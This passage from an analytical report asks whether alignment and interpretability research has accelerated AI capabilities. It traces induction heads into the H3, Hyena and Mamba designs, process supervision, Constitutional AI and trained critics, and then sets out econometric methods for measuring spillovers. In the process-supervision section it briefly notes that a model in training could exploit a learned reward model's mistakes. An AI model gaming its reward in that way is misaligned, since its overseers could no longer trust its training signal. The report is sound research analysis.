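where p is the proportion of recall tokens, and loss is the logarithm of perplexity. They capped the share at 100 percent. For an H3 model with 357 million parameters, the loss on recall tokens was 1.57, compared with 0.69 for a transformer. Over all tokens, it was 2.34 compared with 2.25. The share is therefore 0.064 × 0.88 / 0.09, or about 63 percent. Arora and colleagues report 65.8 percent, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

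In the earlier tests, models had to recall only one item per sequence, always at the same position and from a small vocabulary. *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, by Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang, explains why this was too easy. H3 and Hyena depend on convolutions, which move information by fixed distances. If a model built on convolutions must retrieve information from two tokens back at one point in a text and six tokens back at another, it needs a separate convolution for each distance, and it may need many for a long text. Attention can find the right token at any distance. The researchers therefore created a harder test, multi-query associative recall, in which models must recall several items at varying positions.

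They also ran an experiment that comes close to showing that recall causes better performance. They replaced three layers of a simple convolutional model with attention that operated only on tokens that had already appeared in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, almost matching the 9.44 of a full transformer. When they placed the same amount of attention at random positions instead, perplexity rose to 12.94, so the improvement depended on using attention where recall was needed.

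Architecture designers still use recall tests. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested the main new layer of its Kimi Linear model on multi-query associative recall, among other tasks. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) uses synthetic data to study Mamba's weaknesses, and its reference list includes the paper by Olsson and colleagues. The list alone does not show whether that paper was cited as background or as the source of a test.

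Commercial developers also adopted Mamba itself. AI21 released Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, in 2024, and IBM and Nvidia released their own hybrids in 2025. Gu and Dao motivated Mamba's design partly with the induction head task, but the hybrids' attention layers already recall earlier text well, so these models do not depend on the Mamba layers for it.

### How much credit interpretability deserves

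Some alignment researchers see this chain as the clearest case of interpretability research helping capabilities. Others reply that designers had used similar recall tests long before anyone discovered induction heads, and that few of the resulting designs reached leading models.

| Design | Link to induction heads | What came from elsewhere | Purpose of the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | A test, and a reason to think that passing it mattered | Associative recall, linear attention, state space models | Motivation and method |
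| Hyena | Tests that guided the design | H3 and fast convolution methods | Motivation and method |
| Mamba | One of two tasks that motivated the design | Selective copying, earlier selection mechanisms, a new algorithm for graphics chips | Motivation, and method in testing |

The evidence for use is strongest for H3. Fu and colleagues took a specific task, explained why they thought it mattered and built a layer to pass it. Arora and colleagues also describe their work as inspired by mechanistic interpretability. But a citation count that treated these papers as independent would overstate how widely the idea spread, because Tri Dao co-wrote the H3, Hyena and Mamba papers, and Christopher Ré co-wrote the H3, Hyena and *Zoology* papers.

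The objection about older tests is also largely correct. Arora and colleagues trace work on associative recall from 1969, through Hopfield's memory networks of 1982, to tests of neural networks in 2014 and 2016. The 2014 and 2016 tests closely resembled the single-item version that architecture designers used after 2022. Olsson and colleagues added evidence that this kind of recall might explain an important ability of large language models. A designer in 2016 could have used the same test, but would have had less reason to choose it over many others.

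Gu and Dao could plausibly have arrived at Mamba's design without knowing about induction heads, because the selective copying task exposes the same weakness as the induction head task and does not draw on interpretability research. Asking them would be the best way to find out.

The two hybrids in the *Hungry Hungry Hippos* results provide a rough counterfactual. Gated State Spaces was not designed around these tasks, and it failed the induction head task almost completely. With two attention layers added, it still had a perplexity of 19.8, compared with 19.6 for the H3 hybrid and 20.6 for the transformer, so it achieved four fifths of the H3 hybrid's improvement over the transformer. Without attention layers, H3 was better than Gated State Spaces by 3 points of perplexity. The lesson from induction heads was therefore much more useful to designers who wanted to remove attention entirely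 than to those willing to keep a little of it, as the designers of the commercial hybrids did.

This comparison covers only small models and one set of data, and it does not give an estimate of net acceleration.

It is harder to check whether the designs reached leading models. The commercial hybrids show that Mamba spread well beyond academic research and small experiments. But the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do not publish full details of their architectures, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that they have not used these ideas.

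The chain could also have slowed some people down. H3 and Hyena matched attention on the simple recall tests, which encouraged the belief that these architectures had solved the problem. Eyuboglu and colleagues say they were "totally stumped" when every design passed. Designers may have spent time on architectures that a better test would have ruled out. A study that looks only for successful uses of alignment research would miss this kind of slowdown.

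### Proposed methods and measured gains

A method can be based on an interpretability finding without improving on the best alternative. Mosbach and colleagues found new methods in a third of papers, but these count only as proposals, because a title and abstract are not enough to judge whether a method beat a strong competitor. A gain can also disappear when the competitor improves.

Poli and colleagues, for example, reported that Hyena matched a transformer's quality with 20 percent less computation. Arora and colleagues later compared a Hyena model with 358 million parameters to a transformer of the same size that used a newer recipe, based on Meta's Llama models. Hyena still needed about 19 percent less computation, but its perplexity was worse, at 10.07 compared with 9.44.

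Mamba did better against transformers, though its advantage also depended on which ones it was compared with. With 2.8 billion parameters, it averaged 63.3 percent on a set of standard tests, while Pythia, a family of openly available transformers, scored 59.1 percent at the same size and 61.7 percent with 6.9 billion. Gu and Dao reported that smaller Mamba models, with up to about 1.3 billion parameters, matched a stronger transformer recipe in language modelling but did not clearly beat it. Mamba's more dependable advantage was speed. It generated text four to five times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

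Neither result measures the contribution of interpretability. Comparing Mamba with a transformer shows what the whole architecture adds, including the algorithm for graphics chips and decades of earlier work on recurrent networks.

Simpler observations of what happens inside models may have helped capabilities more directly. For example, researchers noticed that transformers direct a surprising amount of attention to the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens carry little meaning. Keeping those first tokens in memory lets a model process very long texts after discarding most of the earlier tokens. The method's developers wanted to make models more efficient, so a study that sorts research by its authors' aims would count it as capabilities research, even though it came from looking inside a model.

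## Tracing uptake that leaves no citations: the case of scalable oversight

An engineer who uses an idea from an alignment paper to train a model may never write a paper about it, so there may be no citation to count. This matters most at the leading AI companies, which have the greatest influence on when new capabilities arrive but publish only part of their work. Anyone measuring these companies' use of alignment research has to look for it elsewhere, such as in patents, model reports, shared datasets and researchers' careers.

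### How much research stays internal

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their research they publish, because the available figures count only published work. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and found some evidence that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. DeepMind may have become more secretive because of competition, but it had also moved from pure research towards building its Gemini models, so it may have had fewer papers to write.

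The evidence of secrecy at DeepMind is more direct. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tightened its internal review and begun holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Such an embargo delays outside citations, while DeepMind's own engineers can use the results immediately.

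*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 and found that the share with at least one industry author has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a smaller decline in the share with industry funding, from 11 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022. A falling share does not mean that companies publish fewer papers. The five conferences grew tenfold over the decade, so a company could have doubled its output and still lost share.

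Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products, and that what they still publish may be essentially academic research. If so, the published papers are a biased sample, because they would leave out the projects in which a company used an alignment technique to improve a product.

Databases miss some of the work that companies do publish. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to collect them from the company's website. Even then, their data lacked the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's citation total from 17,709 to more than 30,000.

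Companies have also become less open about the models they release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the drop came from new indicators and newly added companies, some of which scored very low. But most companies that appeared in both years also scored lower, including OpenAI (by 14 points) and Meta (by 29). The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and the use of their models after release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that frontier laboratories have stopped disclosing their models' parameter counts.

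### Five other traces

| Trace | What it can detect | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Patents that cite papers | Commercial interest in a published idea | Companies keep many training methods secret instead of patenting them |
| Similar wording | Ideas that spread without citations | Different methods share names, and the same method can have several |
| Model reports and system cards | Methods that a developer says it used | Developers choose what to mention, and cover only the models they describe |
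| Software and datasets | Direct reuse of something another team built | Public counts miss private copies and include people who only tried it |
| Researchers' moves | Routes for practical knowledge that nobody wrote down | A move shows an opportunity to pass on knowledge, not that anyone did |

Researchers can link patents to scientific papers by matching the references in a patent to a database of articles. This works best where companies patent most of what they develop, as they do with drugs. A training method is a poor candidate for patenting, because a competitor could use it inside a data centre without the patent holder finding out. Patents also usually become public about 18 months after filing, which is a long delay in AI. Patent citations also have the errors that Roach and Cohen found.

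To compare wording, a researcher can turn each document into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its vocabulary or meaning. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If two short texts each contain six different words, all given equal weight, and have three words in common, their cosine similarity is 3 / (√6 × √6) = 0.5. A high score between an alignment paper and a later company report might mean that the report drew on the paper without citing it, or that both discuss the same subject.

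In research on process supervision, similar terms can refer to different methods. In the original method, people label each step of a model's reasoning, and a second model, called a process reward model, learns to predict their labels. In *PRISM* (2026), the "process reward model" is a language model instructed to mark each step +1, 0 or −1. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) computes its "process reward" from checks such as rerunning a developer's tests on code or confirming that numbers in a calculation agree. Neither relies on people to label the steps, but a text search would group both with the original method.

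"Critic" is an even less reliable search term. In scalable oversight, a critic points out flaws in another model's work. In many reinforcement learning algorithms, it is a component that estimates future reward, and researchers used the word that way long before language models could write critiques. A search can also miss relevant work that uses a different term. OpenAI researchers trained "verifiers" in 2021 to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and their colleagues used nearly the same method in 2023 under the name "outcome-supervised reward models".

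A developer's statement in a model report is better evidence of uptake than similar wording, since the developer knows what it did. But these reports tend to describe released models, and companies may be using newer methods on models that nobody outside has seen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) described concern inside both companies about models they had not released.

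Datasets are easier to trace because people have to obtain them from somewhere. Download counts are a weak measure of use, since one company can download a dataset once and train dozens of models on it, while an automated test may download it every day. Developers' statements about what they trained on the data are better evidence.

Nolan's figures on researchers' moves come from Zeki Data, a company that used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten AI companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. The figures don't separate alignment researchers from capabilities researchers. They also leave out the most direct route, a move from an alignment team to a product team at the same company. Such internal moves happen between other fields. DeepMind, which built the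 protein-structure system AlphaFold, reassigned most of the system's original authors, some of them to work related to Gemini.

### What an adoption curve can show

Dated records of adoption can be more informative together than separately. Suppose a researcher knows when each of 200 development teams first used a technique. A diffusion model describes how the number of users grows, and may suggest whether they influenced one another. The best known is the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of new consumer products:

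f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) is how fast that share is growing. The left side is therefore the adoption rate among those who have not yet adopted. On the right, p is the part of the rate that does not depend on earlier adopters, since some teams might respond directly to a published paper, for example. qF(t) is the part that rises as more teams adopt, and q measures the strength of this effect, which Bass interpreted as imitation.

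Suppose p is 0.05 a year and q is 0.5. The table applies the equation one year at a time.

| Year | Share already using the technique | Adoption rate among the rest | New adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 14 |
| 3 | 12.1% | 11.1% | 19 |
| 4 | 21.8% | 15.9% | 25 |
| 5 | 34.3% | 22.1% | 29 |
| 6 | 48.8% | 29.4% | 30 |

In year 3, for instance, the rate is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.121 = 0.111. Applying this rate to the 87.9 percent of teams that have not yet adopted gives about 19 new adopters. The number of new adopters peaks in year 6 and then falls because few teams are left.

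Suppose that the teams never learn from one another. Each adopts the technique when computing becomes cheap enough to make it worthwhile, and falling prices raise the yearly adoption rate among the remaining teams from 5.0 percent to 7.5, 11.1, 15.9, 22.1 and 29.4 percent. These are the rates in the table, so the adoption curve is identical. A researcher who fitted the Bass model to it would still estimate q at 0.5, even though no team imitated another.

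A common cause like this is quite likely in AI, where cheaper computing and better language models make the same techniques attractive to many teams at once. Even if the teams did copy one another, the curve would not show whether the idea originated in an alignment paper. To find out, the researcher would need to know who had seen the paper and when.

Secrecy can also distort the adoption curve. Suppose a technique gains 25 new adopters in year 4, 28 in year 5 and 30 in year 6, but the share who disclose their use falls from 80 percent to 60 and then 40. The researcher will see 20, 17 and 12 new adopters, so adoption will appear to be slowing while it is still accelerating.

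### Process supervision

The main argument for classing process supervision as alignment research is that it should encourage reasoning that people can follow and approve. It rewards a model for each sound step, whereas outcome supervision rewards a correct final answer, however the model reached it. In April 2022, the research organisation Ought argued for process supervision on safety grounds in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*.

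In the best-known experiment, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) wanted to train more reliable reward models. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, their paper, also argues that the method has advantages for alignment. In a 2023 talk, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman explained that his team at OpenAI, MathGen, was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. A study that labels aims separately should mark the paper as both alignment and capabilities research.

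Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to competition mathematics problems. People then labelled individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in most of the data. The process reward model was trained on about 800,000 of these labels, covering 75,000 solutions. It scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Four steps at 0.9 each give a score of 0.66, while three at 0.95 and one at 0.2 give 0.17.

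To test the reward model, they generated many solutions to each problem and submitted the one it scored highest. They compared the results with those from an outcome reward model and from majority voting, which chooses the most common answer.

| Test | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 problems from the MATH dataset | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
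| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

Process supervision outperformed outcome supervision on MATH by 5.8 percentage points, removing about a fifth of the remaining errors. But the two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the kind of feedback was not the only difference between them. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large process reward model to label solutions for smaller models, keeping the solutions the same and varying only the feedback. Process supervision still performed clearly better, partly because it caught solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

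This experiment measures an improvement in selecting among a model's solutions. It does not measure an improvement in the model that wrote them, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use the reward model to train the generator by reinforcement learning. An earlier DeepMind study of grade-school mathematics had found that process and outcome supervision gave similar error rates, although process supervision needed less data. Lightman and colleagues think that process supervision, in large enough amounts, outperforms outcome supervision.

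They described the result as a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to make a model safer, so a negative one means that the safer method also performs better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) likewise presented the performance gain and the alignment benefit together. In the LessWrong discussion of that announcement, a reader objected that the experiments had tested only capabilities and connected them to safety by analogy. The objection seems right, because the paper measures how often the selected answer is correct, but not whether a model trained this way would be less likely to deceive anyone.

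Capabilities research had already produced much of the method. OpenAI's 2021 verifiers chose among solutions in the same way, and Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju worked on both projects. *On the Advance of Making Language Models Better Reasoners* (2022) trained a verifier to check individual steps. Someone would probably have tried step-level rewards on harder mathematics without encouragement from alignment researchers, but might not have paid for 800,000 labels so soon, or released them.

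The released dataset, PRM800K, is the clearest evidence of later use. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source project for improving reasoning, trained its process reward model on PRM800K and two other datasets. This is a documented knowledge spillover. The 500 test problems have been used more widely, and developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, have often reported scores on them under the name MATH-500.

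Other researchers soon found ways to avoid human labels. In Math-Shepherd, a model continues a partial solution several times, and the latest step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a later method, PRIME, that derives its process rewards from final answers without a separate labelling stage. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from the proof-checking language Lean.

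These methods keep the finer feedback, but some of the original alignment argument no longer applies to them. Math-Shepherd rewards a step for leading to the right answer, whether or not a person would approve of it. A study that counted every process reward model as uptake of alignment research would miss this difference. It could also overstate the influence of PRM800K, because Math-Shepherd shows there was a cheaper substitute.

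There is much less evidence that process rewards helped to train leading reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed them among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1. Its researchers found it hard to define a reasoning step and to judge whether one was correct, and the model being trained could exploit the mistakes of a learned reward model. They accepted that process reward models could help to choose among finished answers, but trained R1's reasoning mainly with automatic checks of final answers.

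More recent work describes the same trade-off. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are hard to exploit when the checker is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. Learned process rewards give more detailed feedback but can be biased or exploited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits Lightman and colleagues with showing that step-level supervision can improve reasoning, and notes that some systems combine the two kinds of reward. This establishes the paper's reputation among researchers, but doesn't show that a particular company used the method.

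OpenAI is the most likely exception, and the best evidence comes from people's careers. The company's credits for o1, its first reasoning model, list Lightman, Cobbe and Kosaraju among the foundational contributors. They surely brought what they had learned from process supervision to o1, but OpenAI has not published enough detail about the model's training to show whether it used process rewards. All three had also worked on mathematical reasoning before, so their involvement in o1 is not a case of alignment researchers moving into capabilities work.

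### AI feedback

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to make an assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful outputs. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, then learns from the revisions. Next, it compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. A reward model learns from those choices, much as it would from human choices in RLHF. Human raters found the resulting models less harmful than comparable ones trained with RLHF, at a similar level of helpfulness.

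The measured gain is in safety, not general capability. The benefit to capabilities probably comes from cheaper feedback, since a model can compare far more answers than a developer could pay people to read. How much that helps depends on how well the model judges the task.

Asked about synthetic data at a talk in 2023, Lightman suggested that something like Constitutional AI might let GPT-4 judge steps of reasoning in place of people. He called the results so far inconclusive, because models that could recognise a violent answer often failed to notice an obvious mathematical mistake. *Let's Verify Step by Step* does not cite the Constitutional AI paper. A citation count would therefore miss that Lightman, one of its authors, knew the work and was considering it for reasoning, though the talk is not evidence that he used it.

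In its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek cited Anthropic's paper and said it had used "the constitutional AI approach" where answers were hard to check automatically. The model's votes on answers served as feedback, and DeepSeek credited this with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations. The company built R1 from the version of V3 that existed before this training, so the report does not show that AI feedback produced R1's reasoning ability.

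Capabilities researchers were already training models on their own output. In STaR, also from 2022, a model learned from its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer. STaR needed an answer key, while Constitutional AI used the model's own judgement, which also works for questions without one. This difference makes DeepSeek's explicit reference to Anthropic's method more informative than a general resemblance would be. The reference doesn't show how soon DeepSeek would have tried model-generated judgements anyway, given how expensive human ones are.

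### Trained critics

Critic models began as a way to help human raters. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that people found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries with the help of a model's critiques. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code. When the code had naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques over human-written ones 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with it made fewer of these false reports than it did alone.

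These results concern how well people can supervise a model. A critic improves capabilities directly only if a developer uses its judgements to train a model or choose its answers. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that models prompted to criticise solutions step by step outperformed existing process reward models on harder mathematics, where the reward models usually failed to generalise. It also describes MathCritic-76k, a dataset for training critics of mathematical reasoning. In both cases, the criticism is meant to improve models' reasoning, not to assist a human rater.

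According to an appendix to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, before training their reward models, Lightman and colleagues gave their large models extra training on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, including around 500 million tokens of "critiques grading data". So OpenAI was already using some kind of critique data in its reasoning research by 2023. It is unclear from the appendix whether the data came from the company's work on oversight, and a count of the paper's citations would not reveal that the data existed.

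DeepSeek went much further with DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. It trained a verifier to find problems in mathematical proofs, then used the verifier's scores as rewards for a model that writes proofs. It also trained a second evaluator to check whether the reported problems were real, which addresses the same weakness that OpenAI had found in CriticGPT. This is documented use of a trained critic to build a more capable reasoning model.

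This design is weaker evidence of a spillover from alignment research. A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so anyone training a model to write proofs in ordinary language needs a way to judge the argument itself. Capabilities researchers had been training verifiers since 2021 and could have arrived at the design by improving them. To classify it as uptake of scalable oversight, a study would need evidence of where the idea came from, such as an account by the developers or early design documents.

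## Separating cause from correlation with funding shocks and natural experiments

Records of use can show that a capabilities team drew on alignment research, but not that the team would have done worse without it. A correlation alone between the amount of alignment research and the pace of capabilities progress can't show this either, because both depend on talent, compute and investment, and would rise together even if there were no spillover. Such a correlation probably exists, since both kinds of research have grown enormously since 2017, and some of the companies with large alignment teams also build the strongest models.

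### Why the two rise together

A company that raises a lot of money can hire more people for its alignment team and its capabilities team, and buy chips for both. In simple notation,

K = bS + cI + u

S = dI + v

K is capabilities output, S is alignment output, I is investment, and u and v are everything else that affects them. The spillover is b. Imagine that b is zero, c and d are both 1, I has a variance of 4 and v has a variance of 1. A researcher who has no data on investment, and simply regresses K on S, will on average get

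cd × Var(I) / (d² × Var(I) + Var(v)) = 4 / 5 = 0.8

She will conclude that each unit of alignment research adds 0.8 units of capabilities output, when it adds none. A larger sample would make her more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

Controlling for investment would help, but companies keep much of their spending secret, and talent is hard to measure. Alignment and capabilities teams at the same laboratory also share tools as well as money, so both will get more done if the laboratory's engineers write better software for running experiments.

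Causation can also run from capabilities to alignment. Stronger models make new safety experiments possible, and they also motivate people to work on safety. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) recalls that he played down colleagues' warnings for years, until the release of ChatGPT made that too hard to continue. If many others reacted the same way, each leap in capabilities would cause a surge in alignment research.

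Even if alignment output rises before capabilities improve, it may not have caused the improvement. For example, a company that expects to have a much stronger model next year may hire alignment researchers this year.

Economists deal with such problems by looking for a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one group's research but not a comparable group's. They can use the event as an instrument, which means dividing the change in the outcome by the change in research that the event caused. If a windfall raises alignment spending on one topic by $2 million, and the topic then has six more capabilities papers than a comparable one, the estimate is three papers per million dollars. The windfall must affect those papers only through alignment research. If it also paid for capabilities work, the estimate would be too high.

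### Learning from rivals and losing business to them

When one company does more research, other companies may learn from that research, but they may also lose customers to the company that did it. A study that measures only the combined effect could find nothing even when both effects are large, because they offset each other. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated the two effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* by measuring how close firms are in technology and, independently, how close they are in the markets they sell to.

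For technology, they listed the share of each firm's patents in each of several hundred technology classes. The closeness of firms i and j is

TECHᵢⱼ = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| × |Tⱼ|)

where Tᵢ is firm i's list of shares. This is the same cosine that researchers use to compare texts. It is 1 for firms with the same mix of patents and 0 for firms with no class in common. The pool of research from which firm i can learn is

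SPILLTECHᵢ = Σ TECHᵢⱼ × Gⱼ

The sum covers every other firm j, and Gⱼ is that firm's R&D stock, which is its accumulated research spending with older spending given less weight.

Take two laboratories. A does 80 percent of its research on language models and 20 percent on robotics, and B splits its research equally. Their closeness is

(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (√0.68 × √0.50) = 0.86

If B has an R&D stock of $200 million, it adds about $171 million to A's pool. If B worked only on robotics, the closeness would be 0.24 and B would add about $49 million.

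Market closeness uses the same formula, but with the share of each firm's sales in each industry. If A sells only chatbots and B sells only warehouse robots, their market closeness is 0, so A can learn from B without losing customers to it. If both sell only chatbots, their market closeness is 1.

Research by technologically similar firms should raise a firm's patents, productivity and market value. Research by firms that sell to the same customers should lower its market value, but there is no obvious reason for it to make the firm less productive. The 2013 estimates fit this pattern. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) repeated the analysis with nearly three times as many firms and data up to 2015. The table gives the percentage change in each outcome when the relevant pool of other firms' research grows by 1 percent.

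| Outcome | Similar technology, 2013 | Same markets, 2013 | Similar technology, 2019 | Similar technology, 2019, using tax changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | 0.381 | −0.083 | 0.324 | 0.102 |
| Patents, weighted by citations | 0.417 | 0.043 | 0.284 | 0.269 |
| Productivity | 0.191 | −0.005 | 0.236 | 0.287 |

The last column deals with the problem of common causes. Both teams used changes in tax credits for research, which alter its cost for reasons that have little to do with whether a technology is promising. The cost of research relative to other spending is

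(1 − credit − tax rate) / (1 − tax rate)

With a 30 percent tax on profits and no research tax credit, the tax-adjusted cost of research is 0.70 / 0.70 = 1. A 7 percent credit lowers it to 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.9. US states changed their credits at different times, and firms have laboratories in different states, so research became cheaper for some firms than for others. The economists weighted other firms' research costs by their closeness to each firm, then used the result to predict the size of that firm's pool of outside research. This isolates the part of the pool's growth that came from tax law.

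Using tax changes to estimate spillovers made little difference to the result for patents and slightly raised the one for productivity, but it cut the apparent spillover on market value by two-thirds. Lucking and colleagues suggest that good news about a technology may raise the value of every firm that uses it and lead those firms to do more research. ChatGPT probably raised both the value of AI companies and the amount of research they did.

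Bloom and colleagues estimated the social return to research at 55 percent and the private return at 21 percent. The private return is what a firm earns on an extra dollar of research, including sales it takes from competitors. The social return leaves out those sales and adds what other firms learn. The 2019 update revised the social return to 58 percent and the private return to 14 percent. The 58 percent figure fits the productivity estimates. When every firm's R&D stock grows by 1 percent, each firm's output grows by about 0.015 percent from its own research and 0.236 percent from other firms' research. If output is about 2.3 times the R&D stock, that comes to 58 cents of output for each extra dollar of research.

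These methods are hard to apply to alignment research. A tax credit makes alignment and capabilities research cheaper at the same time, so researchers can't use it to isolate the effect of either. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco and face the same state tax rules. They also use similar technology to sell similar products. In the 2019 data, the correlation between the technology and market pools was only 0.43, so many firms shared a technology but not customers. Among leading AI companies, the two pools would be nearly identical, and a regression could not separate the effect of learning from other companies' research from the effect of losing business to them.

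An average spillover may also be a poor guide to any one laboratory. *Heterogeneous Peer Effects with Endogenous Network Formation* (2026) estimates how a 1 percent cut in other firms' research costs affects each firm. The effects varied widely, and the firms that benefited most from others' research were mostly of a different type from those whose research helped others most.

### Grants that came with a windfall

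In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. The department looks for promising technologies, and firms might have patented more in those areas even without its help. But some states, including Kentucky and North Carolina, topped up federal grants to local firms. Two technologies could receive the same federal funding, while one got extra money because more of its grant winners happened to be in those states. The states mostly wanted to support young companies, whatever their technology, so they did not aim the money at the technologies with the best prospects.

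The method does not rely on citations. The department publishes a description of each topic it wants proposals on. Myers and Lanahan compared the words in these descriptions with the abstracts of earlier patents to work out which of roughly 10,000 patent classes each grant was meant to advance. They then counted new patents in those classes, regardless of who filed them. If one firm develops a technology with a grant and another builds on it, the second firm's patent is counted even if it cites nothing and the first firm never applied for a patent.

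The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* gives results from an earlier version of the study, which covered 2006 to 2017. These results depend heavily on how similar a topic description and a patent class had to be before the researchers linked them.

| Required similarity | Cost per patent, counting only recipients' patents | Cost per patent, counting all US patents | Patents by others for each recipient's patent |
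|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | $3.52 million | $2.31 million | 0.51 |
| Medium | $1.27 million | $0.45 million | 1.82 |
| Loose | $1.05 million | $0.30 million | 2.53 |

The last column is the first cost divided by the second, minus 1, apart from rounding. With the loose match, an extra $300,000 led to about 0.29 patents by recipients and 0.72 by others. The strict estimate is much less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $1.43 million to $6.28 million for the overall cost of a patent.

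Some spillovers were negative. For each patent by a grant recipient, firms outside the recipients' states produced 0.57 to 0.77 fewer patents in the targeted technologies, perhaps because they gave up competing. A study of only nearby firms would have missed this and overestimated the total benefit.

The published version estimates that others produced three further patents for each one produced by a recipient. About 60 percent of the spillovers were within the United States, and many were in technologies substantially different from those the grants had targeted. Research on medical grants shows a similar pattern. *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2024) summarises it as finding that an extra $10 million from the US National Institutes of Health led to 1.4 patents in the intended medical area and 2.2 in other areas.

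This is the most useful precedent for alignment research, where the spillover of interest also falls outside the field the funder meant to support. An AI version could match the text of grant proposals to later capabilities papers and software, but it would still need a substitute for the state money. Donors sometimes add to one another's alignment grants, but usually because they like the project, so the extra money would go to projects that were already more likely to succeed.

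### The Bell Labs decree

A natural experiment can also change who is free to use existing knowledge. In January 1956, the US government settled an antitrust case against the Bell System, which dominated the telephone business. The settlement required Bell to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free. Bell had previously asked for 1 to 6 percent of a product's net price. Most of the patents came from Bell Labs, whose researchers had invented the transistor.

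Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared 4,533 of these patents with 70,180 others. The controls came from the same year and technology class, and had the same number of citations before the lawsuit began in 1949. The equation was

Cᵢₜ = a + βₜ × Bellᵢ + yearₜ + eᵢₜ

Cᵢₜ is the number of times other companies cited patent i in year t, and Bellᵢ is 1 for Bell's patents and 0 for the controls. The year term removes anything that affected all patents equally, so βₜ is the number of extra citations to Bell's patents in that year.

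From 1949 to 1954, the two groups received almost the same number of citations, so their citation counts would plausibly have stayed similar without the settlement. They diverged in 1955, a year before the settlement. That would usually count against the design, but Bell had proposed compulsory licensing in May 1954, so other companies had time to anticipate it. The gap closed by 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. In the first five years, the settlement increased follow-on inventions by 17 percent.

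Some companies gained nothing from the settlement, which made them a good placebo test. A general rise of interest in Bell's technologies should have shown up in their citations too, but it did not.

Start-ups and individual inventors produced 32 percent more follow-on inventions, while large, old companies produced about 6 percent more. Follow-on inventions did not increase in the telephone equipment industry. Bell still controlled the companies that bought the equipment, so a competitor with free access to its patents had few potential customers. The published version, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also finds a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

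The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the settlement gave other companies permission to use inventions they could already read about in patents, while nobody needs permission to use a training method from an ordinary alignment paper. The closest equivalent would be a company that suddenly starts or stops publishing. If the Bell result carried over, small developers would respond most, but they don't determine when the most powerful systems arrive.

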